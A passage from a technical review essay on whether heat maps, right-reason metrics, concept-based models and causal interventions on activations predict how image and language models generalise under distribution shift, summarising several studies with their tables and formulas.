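| Gradient penalty | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.11 |

In the view task, ActDiff raises AUC from 0.20 to 0.68, the best result, while the overlap between its heat maps and the marked region falls slightly, from 0.10 to 0.08. Overlap also falls with the other attribution methods, from 0.05 to 0.02 with integrated gradients and from 0.08 to 0.04 with occlusion. (In one place the paper calls the change in overlap a minor increase, but its table and conclusion show a decrease.) GradMask has the best overlap, so a developer who chose by heat maps would have picked it and rejected ActDiff,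 even though GradMask's AUC of 0.49 is no better than guessing.

The results on the site task fit the assumption better, since ActDiff and GradMask improve both AUC and overlap. But masked training has the highest AUC with slightly lower overlap than ordinary training, and its average map shows even more weight on the patient's shoulder, which people usually take as a sign of a shortcut.

Viviano and colleagues now doubt that such maps are useful for diagnosing poor generalisation. Their view-task result is a clear counterexample to the claim that better accuracy requires better-looking maps, but it is weaker evidence that the two are unrelated. Across the six averages in the table, the correlation between AUC and overlap is 0.40 in the site task and −0.21 in the view task. With only six points, neither correlation can be reliably distinguished from zero or from a fairly strong correlation.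 The researchers also plotted every run separately and saw no positive relationship in either X-ray task, but runs of the same method are not independent tests of that relationship.

The regions used for scoring also limit the conclusion. In the site task, the mask was a circle that excluded only the edges of the picture, so overlap with it doesn't show whether a network used the heart. In the view task, the regions were boxes around the signs of pneumonia, but even the best network had under a third of its marked pixels inside them, so the scores compare networks that mostly used other parts of the picture.

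The researchers also used validation images with the reversed correlation to choose settings and decide when to stop training. That favours accuracy after the shift, and a developer without data from the new setting couldn't do it. ActDiff also lowered AUC when there was no artificial correlation in training or testing, from 0.93 to 0.63 on the heart task and from 0.76 to 0.60 on pneumonia.

### Averaging agreement over a whole dataset

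A study of six training methods can't say much about models in general. Bang, Boggust and Satyanarayan, in *Explanation Alignment*, scored 195 ImageNet models that other developers had already trained. Their measure, explanation alignment, is the average agreement between a model's heat maps and the regions people consider relevant:

$$\text{EA} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} A_i.$$

For each image, the agreement $A_i$ is either the IoU of the two regions or the result of a "pointing game", which is 1 if the map's highest point lies in the human region and 0 otherwise.

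The measure did well at exposing planted shortcuts. The researchers added a coloured square to images of handwritten digits. They trained one model with the square's colour matched to the digit and another with random colours. Both models were over 98% accurate when the colours matched. The highest point of the map lay on the digit in 4.8% of images for the first model and 69.9% for the second. The first model's low score on familiar data correctly predicted a failure, as its accuracy fell to 46.1% when the colours were random.

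The score worked less well on photographs of faces, where the models had to recognise a smile. In one model's training data, nearly all the smiling people had black hair. That model's maps never peaked on the mouth, but the maps of a model trained on balanced data did so in only 26.3% of images. The researchers then trained three models on the balanced data and got accuracies of 92–93%. The maps peaked on the mouth in 84% of images for one, 39% for another and 0.2% for the third, which mostly used the nose. The score depends on which valid features the annotator thinks to mark, so a developer who had marked only the mouth would have rejected the third model for using a shortcut, although its training data contained no link between hair and smiling.

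Bang and colleagues tested whether alignment predicts how well the ImageNet models transfer to CIFAR-100, a collection of small pictures in 100 classes. They fitted a simple classifier to each model's internal representation, using one example per class, and found no correlation between alignment and performance on the new task.

The sample is large, but the test has two problems. First, it measures transfer to new classes rather than accuracy on the same task with new data. A model's image representations could work well for CIFAR-100 even if its original classifier relied on backgrounds. Second, a CIFAR-100 picture typically contains one object with little around it, and the researchers suggest that looking at the right region may not matter for such pictures.

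Alignment scores also aren't comparable across kinds of model. With input gradients, transformers (networks that process an image as a set of square patches) got blocky maps and lower scores than convolutional networks. If one kind of model has lower scores for technical reasons and transfers better, pooling the two kinds can hide a relationship that exists within each. IoU scores ranged from 0 to 0.2 with input gradients and from 0.1 to 0.6 with Grad-CAM. The choice between IoU and the pointing game mattered less, since their rankings had a correlation of 0.90.

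Work on language models has also found that better explanations don't reliably come with more accurate answers. *T-FIX* (2025) scored how closely six models' explanations matched criteria that experts in each field use. Most correlations between these scores and task accuracy were weak or statistically insignificant. The study measured both on the same data, so it shows that expert agreement is distinct from accuracy, but not whether it would help predict accuracy after the data shifts.

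A more promising score measures whether a model's saliency maps stay the same on new data, without comparing them with human reasons. *Measuring Robustness of Speech Recognition from MEG Signals Under Distribution Shift* (2026) studies models that identify speech sounds from magnetic recordings of the brain. For each model, the researchers correlated its saliency maps on validation data with those on test data. The three models that used instance normalisation had correlations above 0.95, and the three without it stayed below 0.6. Among the three without it, models with higher correlations also performed better on the test data. Six models are too few to establish a rule, and computing the score requires recordings from the new data, though it may not require their labels.

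### Warnings about single predictions

Some recent studies test explanation scores on individual predictions instead of whole models. They compare the scores with the model's own confidence. As with whole models, an explanation score has to add information to a signal that is easier to compute.

In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) trained a convolutional network and a transformer on chest X-rays from one US hospital, then tested them there, at Stanford and at two hospitals in Hanoi. Each network made 303,768 decisions about whether an X-ray showed a particular finding. Between 47% and 66% of positive decisions were wrong, depending on the network and site, so a reliable warning of errors would have been valuable.

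They scored each heat map by its enrichment,

$$E = \frac{\text{share of attribution inside the chest region}}{\text{share of the image the region covers}},$$

which is 1 if the attribution is spread evenly over the picture. For confidence they used the margin, the distance between the network's score and its decision threshold, and how well predictions agreed on altered copies of the same image. They fitted a formula for detecting errors at the first hospital and used it unchanged at the others. The table gives results for positive decisions by the convolutional network, as the AUC for separating correct decisions from wrong ones.

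| Site | Margin alone | Enrichment alone | Change when enrichment joins both confidence measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training hospital | 0.646 | 0.484 | +0.002 |
| Stanford | 0.607 | 0.487 | −0.009 |
| Hanoi | 0.685 | 0.618 | −0.023 |

For both networks and all sites, the confidence intervals rule out an improvement of more than 0.011. In Hanoi, enrichment alone gave some information about whether a decision was right, but adding it to the formula made the predictions worse. At the training hospital, decisions whose maps concentrated on the chest were slightly more often wrong, after accounting for confidence, so the formula gave them a lower score. In Hanoi the relationship was reversed. Much of the reversal came from differences in which findings the network reported and how often each was wrong, since enrichment was almost no help within single findings at either site.

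Refitting the formula with labels from each hospital did not help detect wrong positive decisions either, though it improved detection of missed findings in three cases, raising AUC by 0.024 to 0.052. But a hospital that has those labels can measure the network's errors directly.

Enrichment is a crude test of plausibility. It measures only whether the attribution falls on the chest, and more than 97% of the convolutional network's positive decisions scored above the level expected from an evenly spread map. It can't distinguish a map on the diseased part of a lung from one on the healthy part. When Chapagai and colleagues checked whether the map's highest point fell on the finding itself, using 520 findings at Stanford, the convolutional network succeeded in 57.5% of cases, against 88.8% for radiologists. They did not test whether these hits could predict errors, and identifying a hit requires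 annotations that nobody has for a new patient.

In *Can Attribution Predict Risk?*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) report a more positive result for self-driving cars. They studied three systems that use images from six cameras to plan the car's path for the next few seconds. To find what a plan depended on, they searched for image regions that reproduce the plan when the rest is hidden and change it when they are removed.

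They then reduced each map to three numbers: how concentrated it was overall, how spread out it was within each camera's picture, and how unevenly it was divided among the cameras. They reasoned that a plan that depends on one small area is fragile. None of these numbers measures how closely the map matches what a human driver would look at.

Together, the three numbers had a rank correlation of about 0.30 with the error in the planned path, and they predicted whether the plan would hit an obstacle with an AUC of about 0.77. Measures of how many objects were visible and where they were gave AUCs of only 0.55 to 0.64, so the difficulty of crowded scenes doesn't fully explain the result. When the researchers fitted the formula on 80% of the scenes and tested it on the rest, the average AUC was still 0.77.

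The remaining scenes came from the same dataset, though, so the result doesn't show that the warning would work in another city or with other cameras. In the hospital study, the relationship reversed after that kind of change. Yang and colleagues also don't compare the maps with a measure of the planner's confidence. Each score applies to one plan by one system, so a developer can't use it to choose among the three systems.

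### How much could these tests have missed?

Explanation scores could have failed to beat ordinary accuracy partly because the models compared were too different. Suppose a model's accuracy on new data is its accuracy on familiar data minus a constant, plus an effect that an explanation score measures perfectly, plus noise. Let the effect and the noise each have a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. How useful the score looks then depends on how much the models differ in accuracy on familiar data.

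| Standard deviation of familiar accuracy | Correlation using familiar accuracy alone | Correlation with the score added |
|---|---|---|
| 15 points | 0.983 | 0.991 |
| 5 points | 0.870 | 0.937 |
| 0 points | – | 0.707 |

The score hardly seems worth computing in the first row, but it would be very useful in the last. The last row is closer to the choice many developers face, between models that do equally well on the test set. D'Amour and colleagues' sets of models would suit this comparison well, because they matched on held-out data and differed on stress tests.

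This objection doesn't explain why the right-reason metrics added so little in Ying and colleagues' main set. The correlation for familiar accuracy in the fitted models there was 0.870, as in the second row, so a score this good should have raised it to about 0.94, but the metrics raised it only to 0.874. The objection is stronger for the ImageNet models, whose accuracies spanned more than 25 points and which Bang and colleagues did not match for accuracy.

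A more serious gap is the narrow range of shifts tested. Ying and colleagues changed how often answers follow certain questions, Viviano and colleagues reversed one correlation in a few thousand X-rays, and Bang and colleagues changed the task. None compared many models under a range of natural shifts, such as new hospitals, cameras or years. A score that measures reliance on backgrounds should help when backgrounds change but may be irrelevant when the labels or image quality change, so pooling results across such shifts would make even a good score look like a poor predictor.

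The negative results also cover only particular scores, nearly all of which measure how a model uses the parts of an input that people marked. Other information about a model may predict more, as *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) found with attention patterns in a population of small language models. A fairer test of heat maps and right-reason metrics would compare models with the same accuracy on familiar data, leave out those trained to score well on the metric, and include subsets like the 55,000 X-rays on which models with higher ordinary accuracy tend to do worse.

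## Why can a model with a plausible explanation still fail on new data?

A model may fail to recognise birds when the background changes, even if its heat map lies on the bird. The map may not describe what the model computes, or there may be a shortcut in the bird itself. The model may also have learned the core feature too weakly to recognise birds without the shortcut.

### The explanation may not describe the model

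Ying and colleagues found, over four million predictions, that a plausible explanation went with a correct answer only when it was also faithful. The predictions came from UpDn models on CLEVR-XAI and included both familiar and shifted questions. Plausibility was the rank correlation between the model's attributions and the annotated importance of each region. For faithfulness, the researchers used two deletion tests:

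$$\text{Sufficiency} = f(x)_{\hat y} - f(x_{\text{top}})_{\hat y}, \qquad \text{Comprehensiveness} = f(x)_{\hat y} - f(x_{\text{rest}})_{\hat y}.$$

Here $f(x)_{\hat y}$ is the model's confidence in its own answer, $x_{\text{top}}$ is the input with only the regions the explanation ranks highest, and $x_{\text{rest}}$ is the input without those regions. A faithful explanation has a low sufficiency score, because the top regions alone preserve the model's confidence, and a high comprehensiveness score, because confidence drops without them. Each score is an average over three cutoffs, the top 10%, 25% and 50% of regions.

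They then sorted the predictions into three groups by faithfulness and fitted a curve of accuracy against plausibility in each. Accuracy rises with plausibility from about 12.5% to about 90% in the most faithful group, but stays almost flat in the least faithful one. The relationship need not be causal. For example, easy questions might produce both plausible maps and correct answers.

Training can also improve accuracy while making explanations less plausible. The table compares UpDn models trained with different VISFIS objectives on the same dataset.

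| Objectives added | Plausibility | Familiar accuracy | Shifted accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.29 | 71.4% | 36.8% |
| Alignment | 0.37 | 72.0% | 41.6% |
| Sufficiency | 0.16 | 71.9% | 40.9% |
| All four | 0.23 | 72.8% | 43.8% |

The most accurate model has less plausible explanations than the model trained without annotations. A developer who chose the model with the most plausible explanations would pick the alignment model and lose two points on shifted data. The obvious precaution is to run deletion tests before looking at a map and to ignore maps that fail them.

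### The shortcut may lie inside the mask

Even a faithful map shows only where the model finds its evidence. Suppose a classifier tells landbirds from waterbirds, and the mask covers the whole bird. The bird's shape indicates the right class 80% of the time, both in training and on new data. Some of the birds also have coloured rings on their legs, and the colour indicates the right class 95% of the time in training but only 50% on new data.

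| Model relies on | Familiar accuracy | Attribution inside the mask | Accuracy after the shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leg ring | 95% | 100% | 50% |
| Shape | 80% | 100% | 80% |

The ring model is more accurate on familiar data and passes the mask check, but it does no better than guessing on new data. A penalty on attributions outside the mask is zero for both models, so adding it to training does not favor the use of shape.

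Training a model to combine the two features would not produce a safe compromise either. If the classes are equally common and the features make their errors independently, the best weight for each feature is its log odds of being right, which is $\ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94$ for the ring and $\ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39$ for shape. Because the ring has the larger weight, it determines the prediction whenever the two disagree. The most accurate combination therefore makes the same predictions as the ring alone, and shape affects only the model's confidence.

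Someone who suspects that a model relies on the ring can confirm it without new data. On the 5% of training images where the ring points to the wrong class, the ring model scores 0% and the shape model 80%. Recolouring the ring in a few pictures would also work. Both checks require knowing what to vary, which the heat map doesn't show.

*Right for the Right Concept* (Stammer, Schramowski and Kersting, 2020) gives a simple example with handwritten digits, where each digit has its own colour in the training images. A network scored 100% on those images but 23% on test images with different colours. When it mistook a zero for a nine because the zero had the nines' colour, the heat map was still on the digit, where it should be.

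They also built a harder dataset, CLEVR-Hans3, from computer-generated scenes with several objects. Scenes in the first class contain a large cube and a large cylinder, and the cube is always gray in training but has a random color in testing. In the second class, a small sphere is always metal in training but can be rubber in testing. The third class has no shortcut. An ordinary network scored 99.6% on validation scenes with the shortcuts and 70.3% on test scenes without them. The researchers then supervised its explanations with exact masks of the relevant objects. The explanations shifted to those objects, but test accuracy rose only to 70.8%. On a version with seven classes, the same supervision raised test accuracy from 84.5% to 89.3%. Masks can therefore still help when some of a model's errors come from relying on the wrong objects.

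Their remedy is to explain and correct the model in terms of concepts. One module converts the scene into a table of each object's shape, size, material and colour, and a second module predicts the class from the table. Attributions then apply to table entries such as "gray", which a person can mark as irrelevant. Without correction, this model also learned the shortcuts and scored 81.7% on the CLEVR-Hans3 test, but feedback on the table entries raised its score to 91.3%.

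That feedback consisted of the true class rules, which most developers could not supply. The researchers also tried a single instruction, never to use gray. With that instruction, accuracy on the first class rose from 53.0% to 83.5%, but accuracy over all three classes rose only from 81.7% to 83.3%. Since the classes are the same size, average accuracy on the other two must have fallen from about 96% to 83%.

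Concept labels can be misleading too. A concept bottleneck model predicts named concepts first, then uses only those to predict the class. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025) lists leakage, where a concept's score also carries information unrelated to the concept, among the main weaknesses of these models. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (2026) gives an example from bird photographs, in which the model often responded to the head even for unrelated concepts when every image of a species had the same concept labels. Labelling each image separately brought the responses closer to the right body parts. Before trusting feedback on a concept, a developer should check that its score changes when the concept does and not when something else does.

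### The shortcut may have no location

Viviano and colleagues suggest that the cause of poor generalisation may not always have a location in the image. Blur, texture and image compression each affect a whole region at once, and the heat maps in Adebayo and colleagues' tests failed to detect blur. When a shortcut is spread across the whole image, no mask can separate it from the object.

A penalty on pixel gradients is also nearly blind to such shortcuts. Suppose one hospital's scanner makes every pixel slightly brighter, and a model's output is three times the average brightness of an image with $N = 224 \times 224 = 50{,}176$ pixels. Each pixel then has a gradient of $3/N$. If a mask marks 70% of the pixels as irrelevant, the squared-gradient penalty is

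$$0.7N\left(\frac{3}{N}\right)^2 = \frac{6.3}{N} \approx 0.00013.$$

A model that relied equally strongly on a single irrelevant pixel would incur a penalty of 9, about 70,000 times as much. Yet raising the brightness of every pixel by 1 changes the first model's output by 3, the same change the second model shows when that one pixel is raised by 1. Even if a much stronger penalty removed the gradients outside the object, the model could still use the object's own pixels to detect the brightness.

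The derivative along the direction "every pixel gets brighter" is the sum of all the gradients, which is 3. So a penalty on that derivative would catch the shortcut. Dreyer, Pahde and colleagues (2023), in *From Hope to Safety*, apply this idea inside the network, where a single direction can represent something more complicated than brightness. They find a direction $v$ for the unwanted concept, as TCAV does, and penalise the output's sensitivity to the internal representation $h$ along that direction:

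$$L = L_{\text{answers}} + \lambda\left(v^\top \frac{\partial f}{\partial h}\right)^2.$$

This approach needs labels for the concept but no outlines. It also needs a direction that matches the concept, and Dreyer and colleagues warn that common ways of fitting one, such as support vector machines, tend to produce directions that diverge from it. A direct test is to apply the blur, compression or brightness change to whole images and measure how often the predictions change.

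### The measurement may mislead

Sometimes an attribution method assigns almost no importance to a feature the model relies on, even though a mask could isolate that feature. Input gradients can fail this way when the model's output has levelled off. *Gradients of Counterfactuals* (2016) measured how common this levelling off is in Inception, a large image classifier, by raising the brightness of each image from zero to normal. For most images, the score for the predicted class stopped changing much at a fifth of normal brightness. At full brightness, the gradient can therefore be tiny even for features that produced the prediction. Integrated gradients avoid this problem, and R4's search for the worst gradient nearby helps if it reaches beyond the region where the output is flat.

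Deleting features measures larger changes, but it creates inputs unlike anything in the training data. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) gives the example of a language model trained to classify single words as positive or negative. The usual way to measure a word's importance is to replace it with a blank token and record how far the model's confidence falls. But the blank token never appeared in the training data for this task, so the model's output for it depends largely on the model's starting weights and training settings.

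Suppose two versions of the classifier both give "awful" a 98% probability of being negative. When the word is replaced with a blank, that probability falls to 90% in one version and 20% in the other. If the word's importance is measured by this drop, it is 0.08 in the first version and 0.78 in the second, even though both give the word itself the same probability.

Hase and colleagues accept that, for a given trained model, the confidence fell because the word was missing. But they object that people expect an importance score to reflect what the model learned from data, and here the score partly reflects the random seed.

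Researchers removed the same random words in five different ways and compared the model's accuracy. On short film reviews, replacing the words with vectors of zeros lowered BERT's accuracy by up to 10.5 percentage points more than replacing them with its blank token. Both methods removed the same information, so the difference must come from how BERT responds to unfamiliar inputs.

Counterfactual training adds a copy of every training example with most of its words removed and its label unchanged, so that the training data includes inputs with deleted words. This improved accuracy on such inputs by up to 22.9 points but lowered ordinary test accuracy by an average of 0.7 points across six datasets.

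Counterfactual training also changed the measured quality of explanations. On one question-answering dataset, the best explanations from a random search had a comprehensiveness of 55.8 for ordinary models but 31.6 after counterfactual training. The ranking of methods can change too. For pairs of sentences, the explanation method Anchors had a better sufficiency score than LIME on ordinary models (11.9 against 20.0, where lower is better) but a worse one after counterfactual training (31.0 against 27.1). The same doubt applies to the deletion tests in Ying and colleagues' study for models that had not trained on inputs with missing regions.

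Counterfactual training has to happen before anyone explains the model, and it produces a somewhat different model. It could also encourage shortcuts, because the few words left in an input may not determine the label, and the model then has to predict the label from whatever usually accompanies it. A developer who can edit the suspected feature realistically, for example by changing the colour of a leg ring, avoids both problems.

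### Suppressing a shortcut can weaken the core feature

A model that no longer uses a shortcut needs something else to rely on. Wang, He and Cui (2026), in *From Objectives to What Models Learn*, use the physics of phase transitions to work out when a model trained with invariant-learning penalties keeps the core feature. Invariant learning compares several training environments, such as different hospitals, and suppresses features whose connection with the label varies between them. These methods don't use explanations, but they also have to suppress one feature without losing another.

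In their simplest model, a feature's weight $\beta$ is the product of two trained parameters, and the penalty acts on the square of one of them. With a penalty of strength $\lambda$, the weight settles at

$$|\beta| = \frac{\max\!\big(0,\; |a| - \sqrt{\mu(\mu + \lambda\gamma)}\big)}{m},$$

where $a$ measures how strongly the feature predicts the label in training, $\gamma$ how much it varies between environments, and $\mu$ the strength of weight decay. The constant $m$ is 1 for a feature on a standard scale. Suppose $\mu = 0.1$, the shortcut has $a = 0.9$ and $\gamma = 1$, and the core feature has $a = 0.6$ and $\gamma = 0.1$.

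| Penalty strength | Shortcut weight | Core weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| 8 | 0 | 0.3 |
| 35 | 0 | 0 |

Any strength from 8 up to 35 removes the shortcut and keeps some of the core feature, but even at 8, the core feature has lost 40% of its weight. If the core feature varied between environments as much as the shortcut, its weight would reach zero at a strength of 3.5, so no setting would remove only the shortcut.

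Wang and colleagues confirmed the pattern in experiments with artificial data. AUC on shifted data improved only when suppressing the shortcut left the core feature intact. The penalty began to damage core features at a lower strength with 256 examples per environment than with 8,192, probably because small samples make a stable feature look variable.

Another experiment combined an ordinary shortcut with two features that are unreliable separately but reliable together. For example, if $x_1 = c + e$ and $x_2 = c - e$, and $e$ changes from one environment to the next, neither feature is stable but their sum is always $2c$. A penalty on each feature separately removed this combination along with the shortcut, while a penalty that accounted for how the features vary together preserved it. Masks also mark features one by one, so they may cause the same problem. But the researchers supplied the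 information that the second penalty used, and a few training environments are generally not enough to infer it.

Learning a shortcut can make a network rely less on core features. Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, divided image networks into six blocks of layers and trained some blocks on data with a shortcut and the others on clean data. Training all the blocks of one network on bird photographs with matching backgrounds raised its error rate on clean photographs from 2.1% to 18.2%. No single block accounted for the effect. Earlier layers mostly encoded the shortcut, and later layers mostly stopped using the core features.

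When nearly all the images contained a shortcut, training only the last layer on clean data removed 67–88% of the extra error across three datasets and four kinds of network. The earlier layers must therefore still have encoded much of the core information. When the earlier layers were trained on clean data and only the last layer on shortcut data, the model showed at most 17.5% of the extra error. These results suggest that a developer with a little clean data could try to fix a model by retraining its last layer, then check how much accuracy returns. If accuracy barely improves, the core features are probably missing from the earlier layers. The best place to intervene varied with the dataset and network, so a penalty at one particular layer may not work elsewhere.

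Training may not always preserve core features this well. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) analyses a task in which the label depends on whether two inputs match. It proves that the shortcut inevitably dominates when its correlation with the label is as strong as possible, and that the shortcut eventually suppresses the core feature during training.

Removing a concept from a trained model's internal representation can also remove core features. The usual method is to train a classifier, called a probe, to detect the concept, and then delete the direction the probe uses. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) proves that if the concept is correlated with the label, the probe can also use core features, even when the concept's own features would be enough for perfect accuracy.

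Take a representation with one coordinate for profession and one for gender. A perfect probe for gender would use the direction $(0, 1)$, but suppose the correlation tilts it by 30 degrees, to $v = (0.5, 0.87)$. Deleting this direction changes the profession coordinate to

$$0.75\,(\text{profession}) - 0.43\,(\text{gender}).$$

The removal changes the profession coordinate of a person at $(1, 2)$ from 1 to about $-0.12$. A classifier that used only the sign of that coordinate, and was therefore fair, now misclassifies this person because of their gender. In experiments on four datasets, Kumar and colleagues found that this kind of removal destroyed more of the core features as the correlation grew stronger, until the classifier was only guessing. They propose a score that measures how much the final classifier still depends on the concept, so that developers don't have to rely on the probe.

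Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, offer a more careful deletion called SPLICE. It applies a matrix $P$ that satisfies two conditions,

$$P\,\text{Cov}(h, z) = 0, \qquad P\,\text{Cov}(h, y) = \text{Cov}(h, y),$$

where $h$ is the representation, $z$ the unwanted concept and $y$ the label. No linear classifier can then recover the concept, but the representation keeps its covariance with the label. Among the matrices that meet both conditions, SPLICE uses the one that changes the representation least. The authors also prove that the second condition makes no difference if the developer refits the last layer without regularisation, because every method that deletes the same directions then gives the same predictions. SPLICE can help when the last layer stays fixed or its retraining includes something like weight decay.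 It also preserves any other shortcut that is correlated with the label.

Accuracy can fall even if removal leaves every core feature untouched. Khani and Liang (2020), in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*, show this with a tiny regression. The true rule is $y = 2z_1 + 2z_2$, and there is an extra feature $s = z_1 + \alpha z_2$. The only training example has $z = (1, 0)$, so $s = 1$ and $y = 2$, and it contains no information about $z_2$. Training chooses the smallest weights that fit:

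- Without $s$, the weights are 2 on $z_1$ and 0 on $z_2$.
- With $s$, they are 1 on $z_1$, 0 on $z_2$ and 1 on $s$, which amounts to a weight of $\alpha$ on $z_2$.

If $\alpha = 2$, the model with $s$ has learned the true rule, and removing $s$ makes it worse. If $\alpha = -3$, removing $s$ helps. This assumes that $s$ keeps its relation to the core features. When Khani and Liang changed only the extra feature in their experiments, models that used it became much less accurate.

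Removing one shortcut can also increase reliance on another. If two such features both equal 1 in the training example, the smallest weights that fit are $2/3$ on each of them and on $z_1$. Removing one of them raises the other's weight to 1. Khani and Liang found the same effect in photographs of celebrities, where removing hair colour made a model less robust to changes in earrings. A developer who corrects one shortcut should therefore test the others again.

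To avoid the loss of accuracy, they used the model that relies on the shortcut to label a large set of unlabelled examples, then trained a new model without access to the shortcut on those labels. The new model was about as accurate on average as the original and stayed accurate when the shortcut changed.

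## Can a model's internal workings predict what it will do on unseen inputs?

A heat map on the bird can't separate a model that uses the bird's shape from one that uses its leg ring, because both use the same part of the picture, even though they compute different things from it. The right-reason metrics that added so little to familiar accuracy also measured only which image regions a model used. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 therefore examined a model's activations, the numbers that each layer of a network passes on to the next, to see whether these reveal how the model will behave after a distribution shift.

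Two of the studies had some success, one with single answers from a language model and the other with populations of small models. Their conclusions differ on whether the internal evidence has to help cause the behaviour it predicts.

### Checking that a known computation took place

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, predicted whether individual answers from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open language model, were correct. In one of their tasks the model has to say whether an item's price lies within a range, such as $7 in a range from $5 to $10. Earlier research had found that a language model can solve this task with two checks:

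$$\text{yes} = [\text{price} > \text{lower bound}] \wedge [\text{price} < \text{upper bound}].$$

Each check is a causal variable, an intermediate value that the answer depends on. Huang and colleagues found both in the activations at the whole-number part of the item's price. The lower-bound check was in layers 8–10 and the upper-bound check was in layers 11–12.

To confirm such a location, researchers use an interchange intervention. They run the model on two questions and copy the activations that supposedly carry a check from one run into the other. Suppose the first question has a price of $6 and a range from $8 to $12. The lower-bound check is false, the upper-bound check is true, and the model answers "no". The second question has a price of $7 and a range from $5 to $10, so both checks are true. If the researchers copy the lower-bound check from the second run into the first, both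 checks in the first run become true and the model should answer "yes", even though $6 is not between $8 and $12.

A check usually occupies a few directions in the activations instead of a few separate numbers. If the rows of a matrix $R$ are those directions, each of length 1 and at right angles to the others, the copying works like this:

$$h_{\text{new}} = (I - R^\top R)\,h_{\text{first}} + R^\top R\,h_{\text{second}}.$$

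The first term keeps everything in the first run except the check, and the second term adds the check from the second run. For example, if $R$ picks out only the first coordinate, copying from $(2, 7)$ into $(-1, 4)$ gives $(2, 4)$. A search adjusts $R$ so that as many swaps as possible give the answer the two-check rule predicts. Huang and colleagues ran this search on 10,000 pairs of questions that the model had answered correctly.

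The main method, counterfactual simulation, uses the same swaps to assess an answer to a new question. Suppose the question uses another currency, with a price of £7 and a range from £5 to £10.

1. Run the model on the new question and save the activations that carry the lower-bound check.
2. Take a familiar question that the model answers correctly, such as the one about $6 and the range from $8 to $12.
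3. Run the model on the familiar question with the saved activations copied in. The lower-bound check should be true for the new question, so the answer should change from "no" to "yes".
4. Repeat this with other familiar questions, and do the same for the upper-bound check.

The score is the share of the $k$ swaps that produce the predicted answer:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathbf{1}\big[\text{answer}_i = \text{predicted answer}_i\big].$$

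If 19 of 20 swaps work, the model probably computed the check in the usual way, and its answer to the new question is likely to be right. If only 11 work, the unfamiliar currency has probably disrupted the computation. The rest of each familiar question also influences the answer, and averaging over many questions reduces that influence.

One complication is that the model may skip the upper-bound check when the lower-bound check fails, since the answer is "no" either way.

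### How well the check works after a shift

Huang and colleagues compared counterfactual simulation with two common ways of predicting errors. One is a confidence score based on the probabilities the model gives to the words it produces. The other is a probe trained on the activations behind right and wrong answers to familiar questions. Researchers usually read these activations at the last token (a word or part of a word) of the prompt. Huang and colleagues also trained the same kind of probe on the activations that carry the causal variables.

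The researchers also used four tasks besides the price task, in which the model had to find the name that is not repeated in a sentence, name the country a city is in, answer multiple-choice questions from the MMLU benchmark, or follow an instruction to pretend not to know the Harry Potter books. The shifts changed only things that should not affect the answer, such as the currency or the wording, and the researchers chose changes that lowered the model's accuracy. Every test set had equal numbers of right and wrong answers. The table gives AUCs for seven of the ten shifts, using the best version of the confidence score and of counterfactual simulation in each case.

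| Task and change | Confidence | Probe, last token | Probe, causal variable | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price range, new currency | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.693 | 0.856 |
| Unrepeated name, Chinese names | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.806 | 0.997 |
| Country of a city, Japanese prompt | 0.908 | 0.808 | 0.910 | 0.939 |
| Country of a city, other examples in the prompt | 0.739 | 0.858 | 0.917 | 0.931 |
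| MMLU, distracting option added | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.694 | 0.810 |
| Harry Potter, longer passage | 0.931 | 0.830 | 0.828 | 0.860 |
| Harry Potter, new wording | 0.739 | 0.648 | 0.650 | 0.772 |

Counterfactual simulation did best on eight of the ten shifts. The ordinary probe was much less reliable. On the price task, its AUC fell from 0.955 on familiar questions to 0.627 after the currency changed. On the name task, one rewording of the prompt reduced it from 0.822 to 0.444, which is worse than guessing.

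The two probes differ only in where they read the activations, so comparing them gives the cleanest evidence that causal variables matter. With Chinese names, moving the probe to the causal variable raised AUC from 0.607 to 0.806. In the MMLU and Harry Potter tasks, the causal variable is at the last token, where the other probe already reads, so the two probes score about the same.

A developer who compared the methods only on familiar data might have chosen the wrong one, because the last-token probe beat counterfactual simulation on that data in both the price task (0.955 against 0.907) and the Harry Potter task (0.940 against 0.919).

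In another experiment, counterfactual simulation's advantage over confidence scores grew with the shift. The prompt in the city task begins with two examples of cities and their countries. When both examples came from Vietnam, the model's accuracy fell only from 90% to 89%, and confidence was as informative as counterfactual simulation (AUC of 0.933 against 0.932). When both came from Suriname, accuracy fell to 72%. The best confidence score had an AUC of 0.739, while counterfactual simulation stayed at 0.931.

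The method was weaker on MMLU, where its AUC for familiar questions was 0.785, compared with 0.810 for confidence. MMLU's questions cover 57 subjects and share little except their multiple-choice format, so the researchers could check only the variable that represents the position of the chosen option. This check may catch a mistake in turning a choice into a letter, but it is little help in judging whether the choice was right.

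The main limitation is that somebody must already know how the model solves the task. For the price and name tasks, a short program can compute the right answers, so nobody needs to predict the model's errors. Predictions would be more useful for tasks with no such program, but their mechanisms are usually unknown. Huang and colleagues hope that automated methods will propose mechanisms, and point out that partial knowledge already helped on some tasks. Their search also assumes that a variable occupies fixed directions in the activations, which is not always true.

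Computation is another obstacle, since each swap requires another run of the model. The researchers tested a 13-billion-parameter model on familiar city questions, where counterfactual simulation scored 0.877 and the best confidence measure scored 0.649. For a 70-billion-parameter model, they measured only confidence because simulation would have taken too much computation.

Finally, the method needs the new input, so it can flag a doubtful answer to a particular question, but developers can't use it to estimate in advance how accurate the model will be in a new setting. The AUCs don't provide that estimate either, since they measure only ranking within each test set.

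### Predicting which rule a whole model has learned

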